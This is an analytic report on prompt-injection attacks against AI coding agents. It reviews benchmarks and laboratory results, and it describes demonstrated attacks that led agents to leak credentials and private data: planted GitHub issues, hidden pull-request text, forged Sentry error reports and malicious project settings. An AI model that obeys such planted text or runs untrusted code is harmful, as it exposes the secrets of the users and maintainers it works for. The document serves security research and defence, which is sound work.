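Expiry of access tokens gives less protection if the refresh token leaks too, because a program can use it to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace skill that printed both kinds of token, so a thief who obtained its output could have access for much longer than an hour.

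OAuth also loses some of its benefit with token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service, which it should reject, and forwards it to that service. *MCP Security Best Practices*, a guide from the security vendor Corgea, warns that this bypasses the other service's usage limits, logging and permission checks. A malicious server could also keep the token and misuse it.

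The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore requires each server to check that a token was issued specifically for that server. An ordinary static key has no intended recipient recorded in it, so the wiki accepts it from anyone who has a copy, whether that is the MCP server or a thief.

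## Experiments on instructions hidden in what agents read

A file can misdirect an agent even if it contains no secrets or faulty code. If a bug report, a README or a skill contains an instruction to do something the user never asked for, the agent may follow it. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting such instructions and recording what the agent does.

### Why planted text can work

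Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, and labels alone can't keep them separate. A harness can block an agent from writing to a folder because the harness carries out the write, but it can't block the model from treating a paragraph as an instruction, since that happens inside the model.

Developers therefore train models to obey the right sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so that the model learns to resist malicious instructions while still finishing the legitimate task. Such training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it cannot guarantee resistance, because the model learns from a limited set of examples and then has to judge text it has never seen.

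This judgement is particularly hard for coding agents because a good one follows many of the instructions it finds in files, such as the installation steps in a README, the rules in a rule file, and the changes requested in a bug report. The model can't ignore every command, so it has to work out whether the user would want each one carried out. A request to run a set-up script can look the same whether the project's maintainer or an attacker wrote it.

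### How researchers test for it

Most experiments have four parts:

1. **An ordinary task.** The agent has to fix a bug, for example, and a test shows whether it succeeded.
2. **Planted text.** The researchers put an instruction in something the agent is likely to read, such as an issue, a document or a tool result.
3. **A harmless stand-in for the damage.** They might put a fake password on the test machine and watch whether the agent gives it away.
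4. **A clean control.** The agent also gets tasks without planted text, which show whether it refuses harmless work.

The attack success rate can mislead unless researchers also check whether the agent completes its ordinary task, because an agent that refuses everything, or can't do anything, has an attack success rate of zero.

*CodeIPI* follows this design closely. It is part of Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. CodeIPI has 45 bug-fixing tasks. Ten are clean, and 35 contain a planted instruction: 10 in the issue text, 10 in code comments, 10 in a README and 5 in a configuration file. The instructions are meant to make the agent reveal data (15 cases), run a command (10) or leave a lasting change on the machine (10).

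The agent works in a container without network access. Scoring depends on the hidden instruction's goal. For data theft, the scoring program searches for fake secrets the researchers left in the environment. For commands, it looks for a unique marker in the record of tool calls. For lasting changes, it compares the files before and after the run. An agent gets full credit only if it resists the instruction and fixes the bug.

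| Model | Planted instructions followed | Tasks completed, of all 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 35 (14%) | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 35 (14%) | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 35 (3%) | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 35 (11%) | 100% |

GPT-4o mini followed fewer planted instructions than Claude Sonnet 4, but it also failed more than half the tasks, so part of its resistance may be incompetence. None of the models refused a clean task. Only one planted instruction in the table led a model to say that it had found an injection. The models silently ignored the others that failed.

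Inspect Evals ran 35 cases per model, too few to firmly support its description of the progress from older to newer models as dramatic. The 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate overlap, at about 0.5% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and 5% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6. The results date from 9 April 2026, five days before a correction to the program that detects data theft. Until then, the program had not checked tool results for the fake secrets, so the true success rates may be higher. The runs also included a prompt warning the agent about injections, which probably lowered the success rates.

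Sonnet 4's failures depended heavily on where the text was planted. All 11 involved code comments or issue text, and none involved a README or a configuration file. An agent fixing a bug has to read the issue and the code closely, but it may only skim the README or never open it, and an instruction it never reads counts as resisted.

### Rule files, READMEs and skills

Rule files give instructions to coding editors, and many developers download them from public collections. They should be the easiest place to plant an instruction, because the agent is supposed to obey them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot in *Your AI, My Shell*. They wrote 314 instructions to plant, based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and asked the agents to tidy up the code of real projects according to the rules. With automatic model selection, Cursor carried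 out 66.9% to 84.1% of the planted instructions, depending on the project.

On one of the five projects, the researchers also compared two models in both editors:

| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Claude was safer than Gemini in Cursor but riskier in Copilot. The success rate of an attack therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so a ranking of models in one product may not hold in another.

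The set-up favoured the attacker. Both editors approved every command automatically, and the user's request pointed the agent to the poisoned file. The scoring also counted commands that ran only in part as successes. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run completely. If that share applies throughout, counting only complete runs would lower the highest success rate from 84% to about 75%.

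The wording of the planted text affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of product did. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the researchers changed only how the text presented the same actions, and the number of successes ranged from zero to 19. A low success rate in any study could therefore mean that the agent is robust or that the attacks were poor.

READMEs have less formal authority than rule files, but an agent installing a project treats them as directions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 500 real READMEs and gave them to a computer-use agent, which operates a whole computer, not just a code editor. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model. In the condition where the attack worked most often, the agent sent a private file to an outside server in 85% of tests.

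This seems to contradict CodeIPI, in which Sonnet 4 followed none of the ten instructions in READMEs. The newer model may partly explain this, but the tasks also differ. Kao and colleagues asked for an installation, so the README was central to the work, while in CodeIPI it was background for a bug fix.

Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation, where 46% to 79% of attempts succeeded. Those figures count calls to a function that would have leaked data, so they aren't comparable with the 85%, which counts files that arrived. An agent can follow the hidden instructions without leaking anything. OpenDevin, for example, prepared the transfer as instructed, but its container blocked the connection.

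Fifteen participants from a European university each reviewed three of the READMEs, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. They had been asked to improve the clarity of the text, not to look for attacks, so the result is better evidence about casual reading than about security reviews.

Skills, which combine instructions with code, have been tested with newer models. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model with 1,070 malicious skills each. The share of tests in which the harmful action ran ranged from 2.3% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to 27.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent, with GLM-4.7. The paper's headline range of 11.6% to 33.5% is higher because it includes cases in which the agent wrote harmful code but didn't run it.

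Technical errors distort two of the eight results. In Codex with GPT-5.4, 61% of the tests crashed or timed out, and the published attack success rate of 3.8% counts these as failed attacks. The harmful action ran in 9.8% of the 417 tests that worked. Leaving out the tests with errors also raises the rate for OpenHands with the model MiniMax-M2.5 from 25.5% to 72%. These corrected rates are rough because the tests left out may have differed from the others.

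The harness mattered here too. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful action in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code, about a tenth of its rate in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands. That large increase weakens Qu and colleagues' conclusion that good safety training makes the harness's protection almost redundant, because Sonnet 4.6 is the example they cite.

The researchers wrote 81 of the 1,070 skills by hand and had a model generate the rest from them, so many of the skills are similar. An agent that recognises one skill as malicious will probably recognise many of its variants, which means the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow.

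Attackers might also want an agent to write insecure code rather than run a command. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested this with malicious versions of the files where agents keep notes and guidance. The share of secure code changed by at most 8 percentage points, and it rose in four of six comparisons. The experiment was too small to distinguish these changes from chance. Agents also produced insecure code in sessions where they had flagged the file, so a warning from the agent doesn't mean its code is safe.

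### What the user asks for

Most of these studies vary the attack and keep the user's request the same. *Beyond the Payload*, a September 2026 paper by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues at Zhejiang University, instead varies the task, the wording of the request, and the skills and rules that the user supplies. The researchers planted malicious material in 20 real projects and ran 1,920 tests, mainly to see whether Codex with GPT-5.4 would send a planted secret to a server they controlled.

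| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The paper describes this as a difference of up to 4.5 times, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%. It makes sense that running the tests was the riskiest task, because an agent that runs the whole test suite executes many files it has barely looked at. The same task was also the riskiest in three other combinations of agent and model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates overall, and Codex had the highest, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

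Some of these thefts were not prompt injections in the strict sense. When the task was to run tests, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of runs. The agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. That makes 37 percentage points (0.723 × 0.513), so the other 8 must come from runs in which the agent never read the file. The poisoned files could contain working code, and running it was enough to steal the secret, so a developer who ran the same test command would have lost it too.

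For installation, the same calculation suggests that the attack succeeded in about half of the runs in which the agent hadn't read the file, compared with 26.4% when it had. Reading the file seems to have protected the agent more often than it misled it. One would expect the opposite if planted instructions were the main danger. The study's rates therefore include both agents that followed planted instructions and agents that ran untrusted code without checking it.

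The user's wording mattered much less. The attack succeeded 19.4% of the time with very short, vague requests and 24.2% with plain ones. The paper gives two conflicting explanations. One is that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and find the poisoned file, and the other is that the agent does less work and never reaches it. The data fit the second better. The agent read the poisoned file about equally often in both cases, and in the paper's example the short request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52.

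Even this small effect may be exaggerated. The researchers chose three of 15 writing styles because those had differed most from the plain style in a pilot on part of the same benchmark, and some of that difference was probably luck. Liu and colleagues also varied the user's request and saw between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeed, with no clear pattern. Twenty attacks are too few to reveal a difference of 5 percentage points, so the two studies don't conflict.

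The studies of planted text also count different events as a success:

| Study | Agents | Tests | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | One simple agent, five models | 35 per model | A fake secret, a marker or a changed file | 3–31% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot | 314 per setting | The agent runs at least part of the command | 41–84% |
| Kao and colleagues | A computer-use agent | 200 per sample, three samples | A private file arrives at an outside server | Up to 85% |
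| Qu and colleagues | Four agents, five models | 1,070 per combination | The harmful action runs | 2.3–27.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mainly Codex | 1,920 | A planted secret arrives at the researchers' server | 8.6–45.5% |

The README study used an older model than any in the skill study, and each group wrote its own attacks, so the table doesn't show that READMEs are more dangerous than skills. A fair comparison would test the same agent with the same instruction in each kind of file.

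### The laboratories' own scores

AI companies test newer models than most academic papers do. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack its models with planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the attacks' average success rates in August 2026 as 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When the attacker posed as the user and directly tried to override the system prompt, Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time. Models evidently resist a user's attempts to override their system prompt more reliably than they resist instructions planted in documents.

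In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Its failure rate was therefore 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

An outside test shows a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, a threefold improvement. The improvement was probably smaller than in the internal test because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, which also produced the internal test's attacks, whereas people wrote the attacks in Gray Swan's contests.

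The attack success rates Anthropic reports have also fallen quickly. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Both figures appear to be rates per attempt. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in all four settings it tests: coding, tool use, computer use and browsing.

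Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's benchmark, in a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, but its scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled. Anthropic's models had no safeguards specifically against prompt injection, only its standard classifiers for blocking dangerous requests. In some scenarios, these classifiers switch the conversation to Opus 4.8, so part of Fable 5.1's score reflects Opus 4.8's responses.

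Gray Swan selects attacks that worked against several models, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the contestants' attempts. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models later do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't in it. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that contestants had not attacked. This makes its own models easier to compare with each other, but the scores don't measure how Fable 5.1 would do against people who had spent weeks attacking it.

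It is tempting to compare coding with browsing, since a browser shows an agent pages by anyone at all. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these results without added safeguards:

| Model | Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% |
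| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% |

For the two older models, the attack success rate in browsing is more than four times the rate in computer use, but the two columns probably use different units. The browsing figure for Mythos Preview is 1 of 148 cases, and the other two correspond to 119 and 82 of 148. If a case counts as failed when any of several attempts succeeds, the browsing rate will be higher than a per-attempt rate even if the agent is equally robust in both settings. The coding rates of 0.41% and 2.09% are for other models. These results show large improvements within each setting, but not whether coding is safer than browsing.

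### One attempt and many

A low rate per attempt can still add up. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, close to the figure for Opus 4.8 on coding tasks. If the attacker makes 50 attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

So a defence that holds 98% of the time would fail at least once in 64% of such campaigns. At Fable 5's failure rate of 0.41%, the figure would be about 19%.

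Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. It is too high if some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose the attack always works in two of 100 situations and never works in the other 98, which gives the average of 2%. Fifty attempts at each situation would succeed in the same two situations as a single attempt, so the rate would stay at 2%.

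Claude Opus 4.6 fell between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25, but all 200 failed in more than a fifth of cases. This suggests that the model was reliably robust in some situations and weak in others.

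The formula gives too low a result if the attacker learns from failures. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this by having one language model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered the earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time. They ran 945 of these battles with three models in both roles:

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
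|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped after one round. The increase alone doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. A separate experiment in three scenarios gives stronger evidence of learning. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history won none of 36.

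Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. In one scenario, the defender had to protect a secret contained in its own session. In a larger repeat of that test, Opus gave the secret away in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, the attacker invented an authority for its request, and Gemini fell for this in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. A company that chose Opus for its lower average would have picked the worse model for protecting passwords, at least in the first scenario. The defenders in these tests used no tools, so the rates don't transfer directly to coding agents.

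Fixed collections of attacks miss much of this adaptation. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles, and the attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model but in only 11.8% against a different one. A new model can therefore do well on old attacks because they were tailored to its predecessors. This fits Anthropic's observation that models do worse on Gray Swan's benchmark if contestants had attacked them directly.

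The researchers also ran a public competition in March and April 2026, in which teams built attackers and defenders around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 scored battles, or about 20%. Their success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the strongest and weakest defenders, even though both used the same model. This agrees with the results for Cursor, Copilot and OpenHands, where the harness often mattered as much as the model.

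An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims, as in Anthropic's example of sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.21%, about two of the thousand agents would obey on average. But the agents may all use the same model and read the same text, so their failures are likely to cluster. Most emails would then fool almost none of the agents, and an occasional one would fool a large share of them. The average would be the same as with independent failures, but the worst case would be much worse.

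### What a success rate leaves out

All these rates apply only once an attack has reached the agent. Researchers put the malicious text in a file that the agent will probably open, and Qu and colleagues assume that the agent has already loaded the malicious skill. OpenAI's percentages likewise describe attempts in its test environments, and TechRepublic points out that they are not the probability of a real breach.

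The chance of harm in an ordinary session depends on several steps:

chance of harm = chance that malicious text is present × chance that the agent reads it × chance that the agent obeys × chance that the action does damage

Experiments mostly measure the third factor, sometimes together with the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads malicious text in one session in 10,000, obeys it 2% of the time and always does damage when it obeys. Then one session in 500,000 is harmful. But if an agent automatically reads every bug report on a public project, an attacker can submit malicious text at any time and keep trying. The first two factors are then close to 1, and the same 2% rate is a serious risk.

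*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) scanned two million READMEs and found hidden text that could steer an agent in 1,864 repositories, or roughly one in 1,100. It counted this text regardless of intent, so the total includes harmless notes to AI assistants. Multiplying that share by a laboratory's success rate would not reliably estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the laboratory rate comes from attacks that researchers wrote to succeed.

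## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on working products

Security researchers have carried out similar attacks on products that developers use every day. A demonstration needs only one success, so it gives no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures. It proves that a stranger's text could lead to a harmful action in a particular version of a product with particular settings, but not that anyone else had used the same route or that many users had those settings. Evidence that attackers have used such routes has to come from incidents such as the theft involving the package of Cline, another coding agent.

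### Bug reports and code reviews

GitHub users report bugs by opening issues and propose code changes by opening pull requests. In most public repositories, anyone with an account can do both.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue planted in a public repository led an agent to leak information from private ones. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to a demonstration account through GitHub's official MCP server. The agent had access to all of the account's repositories, both public and private. When the user asked about open issues in the public repository, the agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions and published private information in a public pull request. This included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

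The MCP server delivered an issue that the user was allowed to read and created a pull request that the user was allowed to create, so it had no bug to fix. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub "alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches". Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

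Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce this. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak, because the data had to move from a private repository to a public one. It would also stop a developer from having the agent apply the same fix to two repositories in one session.

An attentive user could have stopped the leak too, since Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. But according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", though they didn't measure how many do. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, now an old model, so it doesn't show whether a current model would follow the instructions in the same issue.

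In August 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced secret scanning for its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories, partly to stop injected instructions from leaking credentials. The scanning could catch an access token being written into a pull request. It would probably not have caught the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the leaked salary doesn't look like a credential.

A similar case involved Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. The security company Manifold Security published it on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by another security vendor. The attacker needed access to one project, so a contractor or colleague could carry out the attack, but a stranger on the internet could not. The attacker hid text in the description of a pull request, where a browser didn't display it but the reviewer's agent could read it. The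 agent acted with the reviewer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, so it could retrieve wiki pages from a second project that the attacker had no right to see.

The safeguard against prompt injection that Microsoft had built into its Azure DevOps MCP server didn't cover pull request descriptions, according to the security company Aviatrix. Microsoft was responsible for fixing this omission. Invariant Labs had found no comparable one in GitHub's server.

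### Agents in automated build systems

Invariant Labs' attack could begin only when the user asked about the issues, but agents in automated build systems often start automatically. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a set of tasks called a workflow whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of an issue. The workflow runs on a temporary machine that may hold some of the project's secrets. If the workflow uses a coding agent, those secrets usually include an API key for the model and a token for the repository.

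Security researcher Aonan Guan showed that outsiders could steal such secrets from three agents. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes the attacks, which he developed partly with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

| Agent | Where the outside text was | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | Blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation and paid $100 |
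| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | A Gemini API key | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | A hidden part of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

The first two agents started as soon as the outside text arrived. Copilot started only after someone with access to the repository assigned it the issue, but that person couldn't see the instructions, because GitHub doesn't display the hidden comment that contained them. The agents leaked all the credentials through GitHub itself, as public comments, log entries or committed files, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

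Copilot also had three protections that didn't depend on the model: a filter that kept secrets away from shell commands, a secret scanner, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall could block connections to unknown servers, but it had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent needed to publish code there.

The attack through a pull request title threatened projects that had chosen a setting that makes secrets available to workflows started from forks. Outsiders usually propose changes from their own fork of the repository, and Guan notes that by default GitHub doesn't give secrets to these workflows. Guan says some projects have chosen such a setting but doesn't say how many.

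Microsoft (2026) found a weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub workflows. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from the workflow's secrets but had not isolated its file-reading tool in the same way. An outsider might therefore have obtained the Anthropic API key by writing an issue or comment that the agent read. Microsoft confirmed this in its own test repository, with a workflow that people without write access could start. It reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix six days later.

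### Novee Security's attacks on the vendors' own projects

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents on each company's own repositories with the default configuration, so the companies could not blame the results on his settings, as vendors often can. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the build systems. He presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

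The outside text came from GitHub issues, which any user could open. An attacker's potential gain depended on the workflow. In Google's case, the agent's credentials included write access to a repository with over 100,000 stars, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk. An attacker could have used this access to change code that many people install.

The three companies repaired their products in different ways:

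- **Anthropic** patched the Claude Code Action three times over about three months. After each patch, Meged found another route to the secrets. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists the vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-54316 for these flaws.
- **Google** redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. Witts reports that Google gave the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum, while the notes on the talk attribute the score to Meged.
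- **OpenAI** had run two passes of Codex in the same workspace, which allowed the pass that handled a stranger's text to alter the instructions for a pass with more authority. It split them into separate jobs with separate copies of the project.

Meged traced all of these flaws to the same kind of mistake. One part of the harness labels something as safe, such as a command that only reads files, and another part later relies on that label in a riskier situation. Reading any file is fairly harmless on a machine without secrets, but in a build system it can expose every credential the workflow holds.

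*GitInject* (2026), a study of injection in build systems, found about 30,300 public workflow files that mentioned the Claude Code Action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. These counts show how widely developers use the agents, but not how many projects an outsider could have attacked, because one repository can have several such files and some workflows can be started only by trusted colleagues.

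### Forged error reports

Sentry collects error reports from websites and applications. A website that uses it has to include a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key can't be used to read reports, but anyone who finds it can send a false one.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls its attack "agentjacking". Tenet sent Sentry false error reports that imitated Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent retrieved a false report through Sentry's MCP server and used its own shell access to run Tenet's code on the developer's machine. The code ran with all the developer's privileges, so it could access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

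According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, instructions in the prompt to ignore untrusted data did not stop the agents from running the code. This is a limited test of such instructions because Tenet wrote its reports to look trustworthy.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted injected reports. To be vulnerable, an organisation must also have a developer who has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it about errors. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on its reports. Even if each belonged to a different one of the 2,388 organisations, that would confirm the full attack at only about 4% of them. The true share of vulnerable organisations could be higher, because the others may have had agents that never read a false report during the test.

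Published accounts also disagree about what Tenet tested. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, says in its post that the 100 agents acted "in controlled testing", while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes more than 100 real-world targets. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* places the agents at more than 100 companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but Forkast reports that rate for Claude Code alone, so the figure can't show that the three agents were equally vulnerable.

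If the agents did belong to outside companies, Tenet's agentjacking test is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own account, because it shows that real developers had the settings the attack requires. It does not show that criminals have used the attack, since the code that ran was Tenet's test code.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026 and published its findings six days later. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called a root-level fix "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one piece of text. An attacker could avoid such a filter by changing the wording. But it is hard to see how Sentry could reliably reject false reports, because real reports also come from browsers it doesn't control and use the same public key.

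According to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, Sentry describes its MCP server as a service for coding agents with a human in the loop. A developer who must approve each command could stop the attack, but only if they recognise the command as harmful, and Tenet had disguised its command as Sentry's recommended solution.

### Settings that ran without the model

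Check Point found three flaws in Claude Code that, unlike the attacks above, did not require a model to follow instructions in a stranger's text. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) examined the settings file that teams share in a project's repository. Anyone who could change the repository could alter this file, and an attacker could also publish a useful-looking project that already contained a malicious settings file.

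Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project when they open it. Researchers found flaws in which the harness acted before the user answered, or the question left out relevant information.

| What the harness did | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands from the project's settings once the user accepted a vague warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning |
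| Started programs listed as MCP servers before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No MCP server starts without approval |
| Sent the user's API key to an address chosen by the project before the user answered (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No model request before the user accepts |

The commands in the first two cases ran with the developer's privileges, so an attacker could have taken control of the machine. Donenfeld and Vanunu first used them to open a calculator, a traditional harmless proof that a command has run, and then showed that they could gain remote control. In the second case, the calculator opened before the developer had answered the question about trust.

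The third flaw exposed the API key, which Claude Code, like Codex, sends in a header that the model never sees. Keeping secrets out of the context, as Kenney and colleagues recommend, would not have prevented this, because the harness itself sent the key to the wrong server. The researchers also found that a stolen key could give access to files that other developers had stored in the same team workspace on Anthropic's servers.

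### Who can repair each kind of fault

Anthropic could fix the API key flaw with a rule that the harness sends nothing until the user has accepted. Engineers can write a test that fails if a later version breaks the rule, and a single update protects everyone who installs it. The rule works regardless of the settings file's wording or the choice of model.

Nobody can write an equivalent rule for Invariant Labs' malicious issue. GitHub can't forbid strangers to report bugs, and it can't easily distinguish a request to the maintainers from an instruction to their agent. Anthropic can train its models to resist such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Users can give the agent fewer permissions, but then it can do less for them. Each party can reduce the risk, and each can correctly say that another controls an essential part of the attack.

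The attacks on build systems succeed only if text in an issue gets the model to attempt something harmful and a fault in the harness lets that attempt reach a secret. Vendors can fix the harness even if the model can still be manipulated. After Microsoft's report, for example, Anthropic blocked the file-reading tool from opening certain sensitive system files, regardless of what prompted the request.

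Some of these fixes cover more than others. Guan points out that after Anthropic blocked one command in its security reviewer, other ways to get the same information remained. He recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs. OpenAI's separation of the two Codex jobs also covers more than a ban on one command, because it removes the shared workspace through which one job could influence the other.

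*GitInject* describes a case that falls between the categories. A pull request can add a configuration or instruction file, which the harness may then load as trusted guidance for the agent reviewing it. The model still has to follow the file, as in any prompt injection, but the harness has treated an outsider's text as if it came from the project's owner. A vendor can prevent this by loading such files only from the version of the project that the maintainers have approved.

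### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic's documentation for its security reviewer puts much of the responsibility on users. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes its warning that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on trusted pull requests. The documentation also recommends that a maintainer approve workflows for all outside contributors. This is sound advice for a project with valuable secrets, but it makes the product less useful, because strangers' pull requests most need a security review.

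A reasonable argument for leaving such decisions to users is that only a project's maintainers know who contributes to it, which secrets its workflows hold and how much harm a leak would do. Microsoft advises them that no AI workflow should combine processing untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Maintainers can apply this rule without waiting for a vendor.

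The argument is weaker when the vendor has chosen the settings. The notes on Meged's talk describe two ways of running the Claude Code Action. In one, the user writes the prompt and selects the tools, and is therefore responsible for them. In the other, somebody mentions Claude in an issue and the agent runs with tools that Anthropic has approved in advance. Meged attacked the second on Anthropic's own repository. An ordinary maintainer could hardly have been expected to notice that the defaults were unsafe if Anthropic's engineers didn't.

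When Meged reported that the agent could read files outside the project folder, Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. It had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but it said that it would be interested in a way to leak data. Meged then combined the file reading with an output feature to publish the secrets, and Anthropic closed that output. Anthropic's first answer was defensible for a developer's laptop, where the user can read those files anyway, but it was a poor fit for a build system that strangers can trigger.

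Asking users whether they trust a project when they open it raises the same difficulty. Even after Anthropic's fix for the first flaw Check Point found, a project's settings can still run commands once the user accepts the clearer warning. Teams need this because they use such commands to format code or block changes to sensitive files, and a developer who has read the warning has made a real choice. But many people open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is good. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise them to inspect the settings folders first. They also warn that an attacker could use a compromised colleague's account to add malicious settings to a company's internal repository, which developers have good reason to trust.

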